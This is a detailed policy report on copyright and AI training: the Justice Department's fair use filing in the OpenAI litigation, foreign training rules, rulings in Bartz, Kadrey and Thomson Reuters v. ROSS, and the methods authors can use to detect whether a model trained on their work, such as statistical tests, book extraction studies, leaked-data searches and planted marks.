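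The department called training "exceedingly transformative" under the first fair use factor. A journalist writes an article to inform readers, while a developer turns it into numbers so that a model can learn vocabulary, syntax and knowledge from it. The department relied on two recent rulings about AI and on *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 Supreme Court ruling that Google could copy parts of Oracle's code so that programmers could write apps for Android phones. It thought training was an even stronger case. That is debatable, because the Court put weight on how functional the copied code was, and a novel isn't functional in that way.

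The department also wanted the judge to treat training and outputs as separate uses. If ChatGPT reproduces an article, the publisher can sue over that output. In the department's view, though, the output has no bearing on whether the training was fair, and a few bad outputs should not lead to an order that restricts training in general.

Sag mostly agrees but finds the separation too absolute. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to pretend that these stories revealed nothing about why the company copied the books. He would judge the two uses separately but let a developer's handling of outputs count for or against its training.

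The better rule looks like one that considers a model's outputs when deciding whether its training was fair use, and OpenAI in effect relies on that rule. Its lawyers cited the company's safeguards against reproducing books as a reason to find the training fair, and those safeguards would be irrelevant if outputs had no bearing on the question.

Finally, the department criticized market dilution, the theory that a large number of AI works can count as market harm even if none of them copies anyone in particular. It called a judge's use of the theory "deeply flawed", arguing that copyright protects an author against copies that take the place of her book, not against other books in the same genre. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and the department suggested that under the dilution theory she would have owed him money whenever her own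 books competed with his.

Didion is a well-chosen example because she actually made copies, as a developer does and an ordinary reader doesn't. But she wrote at the speed of one person, and people who worry about dilution are concerned with how much AI can produce. The EFF had made a more practical objection in 2025, that it is pure speculation to think *Bridgerton* fans will settle for any romance novel when they could have one by an author they love.

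The department did not say whether a developer may train on pirated books. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the department as sidestepping the issue. This matters for OpenAI, whose lawyers acknowledge that it used books from Library Genesis to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They argue that the downloading was part of a single transformative use. Judge Stein could accept everything the department wrote and still rule against OpenAI over those downloads.

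### Surprise and criticism

The filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, sources told Axios. *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) also reported that no career antitrust attorneys had signed it, although they sign many such statements. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

The Justice Department dismissed the reasoning of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, as "threadbare", so consulting the Office beforehand would have been awkward. President Trump tried to remove Perlmutter in May 2025. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that lets her stay in office during the lawsuit, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Copyright Office has said that whether training on copyrighted text is fair use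 depends on the circumstances, while the Justice Department says that training, taken by itself, is generally fair.

In November, Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Democrats in Congress were demanding to know whether any outside companies had influenced the department's position. Their demand is not evidence that any company did.

Publishers were angry. Graham James, a spokesman for the New York Times, said the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies that needed to pay fairly (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, which is also suing OpenAI, called the department's argument muddled because the department complained about the burden of licensing but took no view on whether licensing could work. More surprisingly, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's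 legal movement, asked the department to withdraw the statement and called its national security argument "un-American and absurd", in remarks that Kint recounted with approval.

The filing did not literally contradict the White House's call for restraint. In the framework, the White House asked Congress not to interfere with the courts. Leaving a decision to the courts doesn't normally prevent anyone from arguing before them, and the department made its case to a judge, who remains free to reject it. The administration had also stated its view in the framework.

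The two documents are in some tension, though. In March, a reader could have taken the framework to mean that the government would wait and see. By September the government was pressing for one result, while its advice to Congress still stood. If legislators hold back so that the courts can decide undisturbed, they can fairly ask why the executive branch didn't do the same. The administration also hasn't said whether it would still want Congress to stay out if OpenAI lost.

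### Could American developers afford to pay?

The competitiveness argument holds only if paying for training data would slow American companies down enough to matter. The sums known so far are not large by the industry's standards. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case, and Machine Herald (2026) described the settlement as the largest resolution up to that point. It was less than 2% of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, had said earlier that year it would spend on AI data centres in a single financial year.

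This comparison is rough, because Anthropic is much smaller than Microsoft and its payment covered books it had already downloaded, not the right to train on future ones. A general duty to pay would also cover far more than books. If a developer trained on 10 billion documents and paid a dollar for each, the bill would be $10 billion, which is an eighth of Microsoft's data centre budget for that year and far more than almost any start-up could afford.

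The department's two economic arguments therefore conflict. If the largest companies can afford licences, fees alone are unlikely to give China the lead, because those companies are the current leaders. If fees would cripple them, they wouldn't be left with an oligopoly. The worry about small companies holds up better, and Congress could reduce it by basing fees on revenue or exempting small developers.

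Sag thinks the main obstacle to licensing is the number of owners. Music organisations such as ASCAP manage millions of rights, but he argues that collective licensing can't work for billions. If he is right, developers could be unable to buy most of their data at any price, because they couldn't find the sellers, while a foreign rival kept using it for free. This is a more serious version of the competitiveness argument, and it doesn't depend on the size of the fee.

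### What other countries allow

The Justice Department's comparison was with competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. That is a point about enforcement as much as about what foreign laws permit, and those laws differ widely, as CEIMIA's *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy* (2025) noted. In outline:

| Place | May a company train commercially without permission? |
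|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out |
| Japan | Generally yes, if the purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner |
| China | No specific exception for training; rules from 2023 tell providers of public AI services to respect intellectual property |
| Britain | No; the exception for analysing text and data covers only non-commercial research |

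China's written rules are therefore less permissive than those who make the argument about foreign adversaries suggest. An American author might find it very hard to enforce her rights there, but that is true whatever Congress does.

Britain may change its position. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented to Parliament after a consultation that ended in February 2025, considered four options: leaving the law as it is, requiring licences, allowing training unless owners opt out, and allowing training with no opt-out.

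Copyright law normally applies where the copying takes place, so a company could train a model in Japan under Japanese rules and then sell it in Paris. The EU's AI Act tries to stop developers from avoiding EU rules this way. It requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. Recital 106 states that this requirement applies wherever the training happened, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe from lower standards elsewhere.

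The recital may not work as well as its drafters hoped. A recital explains the purpose of a European law and guides judges in reading it, but it can't create a duty by itself. A developer could argue that a duty to have a copyright policy doesn't make copying done in California an infringement in France. But the Commission can now fine companies under the EU's AI Act, and few large developers would want to give up the European market over this.

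If the recital holds, it weakens the case against modest American rules. OpenAI already sells in Europe and is supposed to respect opt-outs there, as is any Chinese company that sells there. An American opt-out rule would then add fairly little to what these companies must already do. But a rule requiring permission in advance, like those in the Senate bills, would go well beyond Europe's.

Requiring permission would also give developers a reason to train abroad. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim in London over the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Under a strict American law, developers might similarly train in Japan, sell to Americans and still not pay photographers. Congress could follow Europe's approach and apply the rule to any model sold in the United States, but none of the bills that would require permission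 clearly covers copying done entirely overseas.

### Training continues while the courts decide

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The two sides did not file their main arguments on fair use until September 2026, and appeals could take years more. The related case brought by authors covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in Europe the month it filed its brief, and by the time of a final ruling, hardly anybody will use the products at issue.

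Asking Congress to wait isn't neutral, because developers have kept copying in the meantime. Each company remains free to train at its own risk, and each copyright owner has to sue or put up with it. An eventual victory for publishers would do little for a local newspaper that had already closed. Kint describes the result of waiting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives but each would rather the others paid for it.

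Waiting is risky for developers too, because their possible liability grows with each new model. Anthropic's settlement shows how expensive a few years of copying can become. Some developers might prefer that Congress act now, even if they dislike the rule, to avoid a ruinous judgment later.

None of this proves that Congress should write the fair use rule itself. A hasty statute could easily be worse than a slow court ruling, and the drafting of the current bills doesn't inspire much confidence. But Congress could make the wait fairer without changing fair use, by requiring developers to keep their training records until the courts have ruled and by pausing the three-year deadline for copyright owners to sue.

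## Can creators find out by other means whether their work was used?

For most commercial models, most authors can't find out whether the developer trained on their work, which is the premise of both disclosure bills. But a few copyright owners can learn a good deal without a new law. Published summaries of training data seldom help. Owners can also test the model, search leaked data, sue, or plant a mark in the work before publishing it.

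### Statistical tests

A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than other text. Researchers use this difference to guess whether a developer trained the model on a particular text, which is called membership inference. The simplest score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the text's tokens, which training on that text would raise.

Suppose a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 30% in the novelist's first book and 25% in her third. The first book might score higher because the developer trained on it and not on the third, or just because its sentences are plainer. To rule out the second explanation, she would have to compare the first book's score with the scores of similar books that the developer did not use.

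*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of these tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so the answers could be checked. It measured each test by its AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best tests reached 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, only adjusts the model's score for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

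An AUC of 0.68 is not much use to an individual author. Suppose a developer used 1,000 novels but not another 1,000 similar ones, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that wrongly flags 50 of the unused novels would catch only about 160 of the used ones. If the developer had used just 100 novels out of 1,000, the same threshold would flag about 16 used novels and 45 unused ones, so most authors who accused the developer because their novel was flagged would be wrong.

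Some material is much easier to detect. On the largest OLMo 2 model, the better tests almost perfectly identified a set of school maths problems that the developer had used in training. They did far worse on ordinary web pages, and the study did not include novels.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 small models to learn how scores change when a text is in or out of the training data. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when it was trained twice on half the data, which suggests that repeated texts are easier to find.

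Most of these tests also need the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't see. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared tests that use only a model's answers and found that all of them had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random.

### Why the error rate is unknown

A judge would want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish this false-positive rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it directly would require training the same model many times without the book and counting how often the test still flagged the book. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data, and the repeated training would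 be prohibitively expensive even for the developer.

The usual substitute is to run the test on books published after the model's training ended. The developer can't have used those books, but they mention newer events and use newer phrases, so the test may only be distinguishing old books from new ones. Unpublished drafts of a novel are flawed for a different reason. Reviewers and fans quote the final version once it is out, and those quotations can enter the training data even if the novel doesn't.

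Tests for whether a text was used in training can look better or worse than they are if the used and unused texts they are tried on are poorly matched. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts for quality, date and wording, one test's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two groups, changed by 0.42. On a collection of web pages about maths, one test's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31.

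Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out what a sound comparison would require. The tester collects N unused texts that resemble the suspected one in every way that could affect the score, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of unused texts scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the novelist's book scores above all 99 comparison novels, p is 1 in 100, and an unused book would score that high at most 1% of the time. With only 19 comparison novels, the lowest p she could get is 1 in 20. This guarantee holds only if the comparison novels are like hers and the developer did not use them. If she could find out which novels the developer did not use, she could probably check her own book the same way, without the test.

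A developer could also deliberately make detection harder. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, trained models on paraphrased texts and found that the tests became much less accurate when applied to the originals. They concluded that such tests are not enough on their own to prove a copyright claim. A strong result might still justify asking a developer questions.

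### Books that models can reproduce

Long passages are much stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several hundred words of a novel almost exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights are public on 200 books from Books3. The researchers gave each model a short passage and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The table gives the share of each book that lay in passages a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time, and the share for at least 50%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

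| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | Same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most models had not memorised most of the books, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. As a check, the researchers tried Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data ended. They found nothing that met their standard except copyright notices and popular quotations.

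Commercial models can reproduce whole books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered these shares of the same Harry Potter book, almost word for word, in experiments during August and September 2025:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet:** 95.8%
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 76.8%
- **Grok 3:** 70.3%
- **GPT-4.1:** 4.0%

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. They tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two of the books.

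A more striking claim about books in general has much weaker support. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who co-wrote the Llama and Claude studies, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this figure counts any matching run of five words, such as "two cups on the table", when the usual minimum is about 37. The prompts may also have given away some of the wording, and the study made no comparison with books not used in training. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of hundreds of words, were genuine. He published the critique because people involved in or considering copyright suits were asking about citing the study. They would do better to cite the long passages than the 90% figure.

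Short matches can mislead, because a model can reproduce short passages it never trained on. Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2's largest model continue Wikipedia articles for 10 tokens, and it reproduced text it had never trained on about a quarter as often as text from its training data.

Even a long match doesn't always show where the text came from. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce passages in one book that quoted the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, presumably because those quotations appear widely online. The novelist would need to test passages that nobody else has quoted.

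A model's failure to reproduce a book does not prove that the book wasn't used to train it. *Sandman Slim* was in Books3, which Meta used to train its Llama models, yet those models could produce almost none of the book. Each text changes a model only a little during training, usually not enough to store the words. A company can also stop its chatbot from reciting passages that the model has retained.

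This method therefore works best for authors like J.K. Rowling, whose books are widely available online, and worst for the ordinary novelists whom the TRAIN Act's sponsors have in mind. Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for public models. The more than 3,000 experiments in the 2025 study took 394 days of processor time, or about three hours each, though an author would still need an expert to run them.

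### Searching leaked and public data

An author can search for her name in pirated collections in a minute, at little or no cost and without knowing statistics. The Atlantic put a searchable list of Books3 online in 2023 and one of Library Genesis in 2025.

If the novelist finds her first book in Books3, she still needs evidence that a particular developer used the collection. Researchers already have that evidence for Llama and Pythia, but she might have only a suspicion about the company behind the story-writing chatbot.

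Evidence that a developer downloaded a book doesn't prove that it trained on the book. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had decided not to use for training. OpenAI has admitted using Library Genesis, but an author can't learn from that admission which titles it picked or whether it used them for later models. A developer may also have trained on a book that is missing from the lists, because it could have bought and scanned a copy or found the text on a website.

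Models with public training data are the exception. Shi and colleagues used a program called infini-gram to index the full training data of OLMo 2 and search it for exact sequences of words. An author could search for a distinctive sentence from her novel in the same way and be nearly certain of the answer. If university researchers can index everything a model trained on, a large developer that kept its training data should be able to do the same to answer a subpoena.

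### Inspecting the data in a lawsuit

Unlike any outside test, a lawsuit gives copyright owners access to the developer's own files, but it can be slow and exhausting.

The New York Times sued OpenAI without a list of the articles the company had used. The newspaper attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing its journalism and said they showed that OpenAI had trained on at least 100 of its works and probably millions more. It later told the court that it had to build this exhibit because OpenAI refused to tell the public what it trained on. Few authors could have started a case with this kind of evidence.

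The newspaper and other publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), described what happened next in a July 2026 motion for sanctions, so this account is one side's allegations. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. It instead offered a "sandbox", a closely controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on the company's laptops.

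The publishers said their first week of inspection was interrupted nearly a dozen times. In November, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. OpenAI handed over the results nine months after saying it couldn't do such searches efficiently.

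The publishers say these disputes, including those over ChatGPT's conversation logs, have taken hundreds of hours of lawyers' and experts' time and many flights across the country. At an assumed $500 an hour, 500 hours would cost $250,000. A national newspaper can pay that, but a novelist generally can't, so she would need to join a class action or find a law firm that will take her case for a share of the winnings.

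The publishers also allege that OpenAI had searched for their content before the inspection and concealed this. The public version of the motion blacks out most of the details, so an author outside the case can learn little from it about her own books. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have answered a narrow request for records much sooner. If OpenAI was right that it had no practical way to search, a subpoena might have led to the same argument over who should do the search.

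Much of the later dispute was about outputs. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs like these can show what a chatbot gave its users, but not everything its developer trained on. A TRAIN Act subpoena would not cover such logs.

The Anthropic case was simpler because the company admitted so much. Ertan and colleagues note that the court relied on documents and admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behavior. The documents showed where Anthropic's copies of the books came from. A test of Claude could have shown that it retained a passage, but not which copy the passage came from.

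Discovery can't recover files that no longer exist, though. According to the publishers' motion, the authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over the company's alleged destruction of data related to books.

### Planting a mark before publication

An author can hide a random string in her work and later check whether a model predicts it suspiciously well. Mapmakers used to do something similar, adding fictitious streets to their maps to recognise copies.

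The random choice solves the problem of the missing comparison without anyone needing to know what else was in the training data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article, then ranks all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model had no exposure to the chosen number, it should be no more likely to predict that number well than any other. The chance of the real number landing in the top k by luck is therefore at most k in a billion, or one in a million for the top 1,000.

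Two studies suggest that the idea can work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) put made-up sequences of text into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. It showed that these traps can reveal the use of documents that the model would not otherwise memorise well enough for detection. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) spread random marks across collections of documents and confirmed that the method could work on a model with 176 billion weights. The marks became harder to detect as the training data grew, unless the model grew with it.

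A newspaper with thousands of new articles a year could use this method more easily than a novelist with three books. The novelist would have to work the mark into a story without annoying her readers, and couldn't add it to copies already in circulation. Developers routinely remove repeated text, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this can defeat both kinds of mark. A number in a page footer might disappear even sooner, when software strips out the footers. So a missing mark, like a missing passage, doesn't rule out that the developer used the work.

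Marks are easy to add, but the owner has to keep proof that she chose hers at random before publication. To test for the mark, she would also need an expert and access to the model's probabilities. A publisher could put a different mark in each edition to learn which one the developer copied. The TRAIN Act wouldn't require the developer to disclose the edition.

### What a subpoena would add

| Method | Who could use it | Cost | Certainty | What training records would add |
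|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | An expert who can see the model's probabilities | Low for simple tests, very high for the strongest | Low for a single book | A direct answer about each title |
| Reproducing passages | Mostly owners of famous or widely copied works | A few hours of computing per book on a public model, plus an expert | High for long, unusual passages; a failure proves nothing | Answers about works the model did not memorise |
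| Searching leaked data | Anyone | Little or nothing | High that the collection held the book, lower that a developer trained on it | Whether this developer used the book |
| Inspection in a lawsuit | Owners who can fund a case or join one | Potentially hundreds of hours of professional time | High if the files survive | The titles used, without a lawsuit, but not where the copies came from |
| Planted mark | Mainly publishers with many new works | Low to plant; an expert to test | High if the mark shows up; a failure proves nothing | Answers about older and unmarked works |

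The TRAIN Act's backers are right that only the developer's files are likely to show "with certainty", as the bill requires, whether an ordinary novel was used to train a commercial chatbot.

The outside methods would still be useful if the bill passed, because the novelist could use them to check the company's answer. If the company said it had no record of her second book, but its model could reproduce three pages of it that had not been published elsewhere, she would have good grounds to ask a judge to order another search. If the model could not reproduce any of the book, she would have to rely on the company's records, which the bill does not require it to keep.

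## What courts have decided on training and fair use

Suppose the company's records show that it trained on all three of the novelist's books. Whether she can do anything about it depends on fair use. Both sides in Congress say the law is with them, and each can cite a ruling. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco held, two days apart, that AI companies' training on books had been fair use. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a company's training on legal summaries was not fair use.

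The table sets out the three rulings by factor. The first two columns are based on the Congressional Research Service, and the third on *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the appeals court's opinion.

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use: training was "quintessentially transformative" | For fair use: "highly transformative" | Against: "minimally transformative, at best" |
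| Nature of the work | Against: Anthropic used the books for their expressive qualities | Against | Slightly for fair use: published and largely factual |
| Amount used | For fair use: training reasonably required whole books | For fair use | Against: ROSS took more than it needed |
| Effect on the market | For fair use: Claude's output did not infringe and displace demand for the books | For fair use: the authors lacked evidence of harm | Against: ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw |
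| Result | Training fair; keeping a library of pirated books not fair | Training fair on the evidence in this case | Not fair |

In all three cases, the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favored the side that lost on training. The judges decided the cases on purpose and market effect, the two factors they disagree about most.

The rulings also differ in authority. A trial judge's decision does not bind any other judge, even in the same courthouse, but the appeals court's decision binds the federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners who like that ruling may try to sue there.

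### Where the two book rulings agree

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup considered each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately. He ruled that training Claude on them was fair use. Scanning the print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company destroyed each paper copy and replaced it with a digital one. Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then settled, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning about training.

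Judge Vince Chhabria decided the case that Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors brought against Meta over its Llama models. He reached the same result as Alsup on the first three fair use factors and agreed with him on two points about the market.

First, a model that gave readers copies of the books could reduce the authors' sales. The authors in Chhabria's case couldn't show that Llama did this, because nobody had got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. Later research also found that Llama models could reproduce almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The argument might have gone differently if J.K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, because the same research found that one Llama model could reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book.

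Second, neither judge would count as harm the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Their reasoning is that nobody owes a fee for training if it is fair use, so a judge who treats the missing fee as harm has already assumed that training is not fair use, which is the question he is supposed to decide. Copyright owners dispute this, and they have a better chance of winning the point in New York.

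### Market dilution

The judges disagree about whether a fair use analysis should count the sales an author loses to AI works that compete with her books but copy nothing from them. Suppose a chatbot's users publish two thrillers, one containing several pages of a novelist's book and the other sharing only its genre. Both judges would count the sales the novelist loses to the first thriller, but only Chhabria would count those she loses to the second.

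Judge Alsup compared an author's complaint that AI training will lead to competing books to a complaint about schools teaching children to write well, since those children may grow up to write competing books too. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Judge Chhabria replied that the comparison was a poor one because teaching children to write does not enable one person to produce endless books in a fraction of the usual time. He expected people to keep buying the books they want by famous authors, but thought a beginner writing romances or spy novels might never get noticed.

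Even so, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta. The plaintiffs had hardly raised the argument, and he criticized them for not developing evidence of market harm. He added that the fourth factor might weigh "decisively" against fair use in other cases. That remark is dicta, meaning that it was not necessary to the result and is not binding. Copyright owners who cite Kadrey for the dilution theory are therefore relying on the part of the opinion with the least legal force. Developers cannot easily cite the ruling as a general approval of training either, because Chhabria tied it to the weak case in front of him.

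The text of the Copyright Act tends to support Chhabria's view. Courts must consider the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted work", which isn't limited to sales lost to infringing copies. But courts have never counted every lost sale as market harm. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a parody can kill demand for the original by mocking it without causing any harm that copyright recognises.

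*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, objects that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". For example, if OpenAI had never copied one novelist's thriller, its models would write thrillers just as well, so copying her book has almost no effect. Copyright owners can answer with the same 1994 decision, which requires courts to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A judge following that approach would consider the effect of removing all the unlicensed books at once.

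Chhabria's reading fits the text of the statute better than Alsup's, but an author who relies on it will have to prove that the unlicensed copying caused much of the competition from AI-written books. That could be very hard, because a model trained only on licensed and public-domain books might write competing thrillers nearly as well.

### Pirated sources

Alsup treated Anthropic's downloading as a separate use because the company had built a library "for any number of further uses". Chhabria instead treated Meta's downloading as the first step in training, and reasoned that it was transformative because the training was.

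The facts explain part of this difference. Chhabria's reasoning would not obviously cover the pirated books that Anthropic had decided not to train on. But the judges would probably still disagree about a company that pirated a book, trained on it and then deleted it. Alsup doubted, in dicta, that downloading from a pirate site could ever be fair use. Chhabria would probably allow it unless the authors showed that the downloads helped the pirate sites.

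Sag agrees with Chhabria that obtaining works is not a separate use from training, and would consider a developer's sources under the fourth factor. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court in New York that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

A great deal of money depends on which approach courts adopt. If only the downloading infringes copyright, the company pays damages and keeps its model. If using pirated copies means the training is not fair use either, a judge could also order the company to stop using the model.

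### What the Copyright Office added

The Copyright Office released a prepublication version of its report in May 2025, a few weeks before the two book rulings. It concluded that some training will be fair use and some won't. Judges don't have to follow the Office, but the report gave them a more detailed analysis than either side had offered.

The Office treated the purpose of training as a matter of degree. It said that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that training one to produce close substitutes for the works it learned from is unlikely to be. The Office rejected the argument that training is always transformative because a model learns as people do, partly because a student can't make a perfect copy of every book in a library and learn from them all within weeks. On the amount used, it thought copying whole works was easier to justify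 if the developer had effective safeguards against reproducing them.

The Copyright Office recognised lost sales, dilution and lost licence fees as market harms, though it acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory". It went further than Judges Alsup and Chhabria on licence fees, which it would count wherever a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It would also count a developer's knowing use of pirated works against fair use, but would not treat it as decisive.

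### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence was a legal research start-up that the EFF has presented as a victim of copyright. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had the idea for it during an IBM competition. Its search engine took a question in plain English, searched about ten million public-domain court opinions, and returned relevant passages.

To teach the software what a good answer looked like, ROSS hired a company called LegalEase. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant", according to Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) opinion for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. LegalEase's writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A headnote is a short summary of one point of law in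 an opinion, and Westlaw links it to the passage it summarises. Those linked passages were usually the ones graded "great".

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had first declined to decide fair use without a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Bibas 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, no US court had previously ruled on fair use and AI training data.

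On appeal, ROSS first argued that headnotes are too close to the opinions for copyright to protect them. The appeals court disagreed. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's finding that editors showed the minimal "creative spark" the law requires when they chose which point of law to cover, which facts to include and how to word them.

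The court then considered the purpose of ROSS's use. ROSS pointed out that its users never saw a headnote. The court accepted that using headnotes to train software was "arguably" a slightly different use, but it looked at what the software was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product for the same purpose.

ROSS relied on earlier cases in which courts had excused copying by technology companies. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could send readers to buy the books, whereas ROSS hoped its customers would leave Westlaw. Software companies had copied code because they couldn't otherwise make their programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for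 copying" (quoted in Brinsa).

ROSS also argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, ten times the number in the ruling, so ROSS was presumably counting every headnote it was accused of copying. The appeals court rejected this argument because it regarded each headnote as a complete work and thought ROSS had needed none of them. It was harder on ROSS than Bibas, who had decided this factor in the company's favor.

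The market factor was the easiest. ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

### The Authors Alliance's objection

Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work widely read, thinks the Third Circuit made a mistake before it reached fair use. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court "gets merger wrong" and does fair use a disservice.

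Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. Otherwise, the first person to write down the idea would own it. The rule matters for headnotes because there can't be many good ways to write one that follows Westlaw's instructions. Westlaw tells its editors to state a point of law accurately, stay generally close to the court's language and use no more than 800 characters where possible.

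The court's answer, that editors still have choices to make, is reasonable for a long opinion that raises a dozen issues but less convincing for a single sentence stating a settled rule. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify for copyright, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. A broad reading of the decision could still discourage people from building research tools on public law, which would be bad even if one has no sympathy for ROSS.

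### Why the missing "generative" matters

The court observed that ROSS's product "was not a generative AI, meaning it would not create any new expression", so the court did not have to consider whether producing new text gives training a different purpose. That ROSS's product was not generative is important because a precedent controls later cases with similar facts. OpenAI can argue that its models write letters, debug software and answer questions about chemistry, none of which is the purpose of a novel. It can also argue that people don't stop buying thrillers because of ChatGPT, whereas law firms left Westlaw for ROSS.

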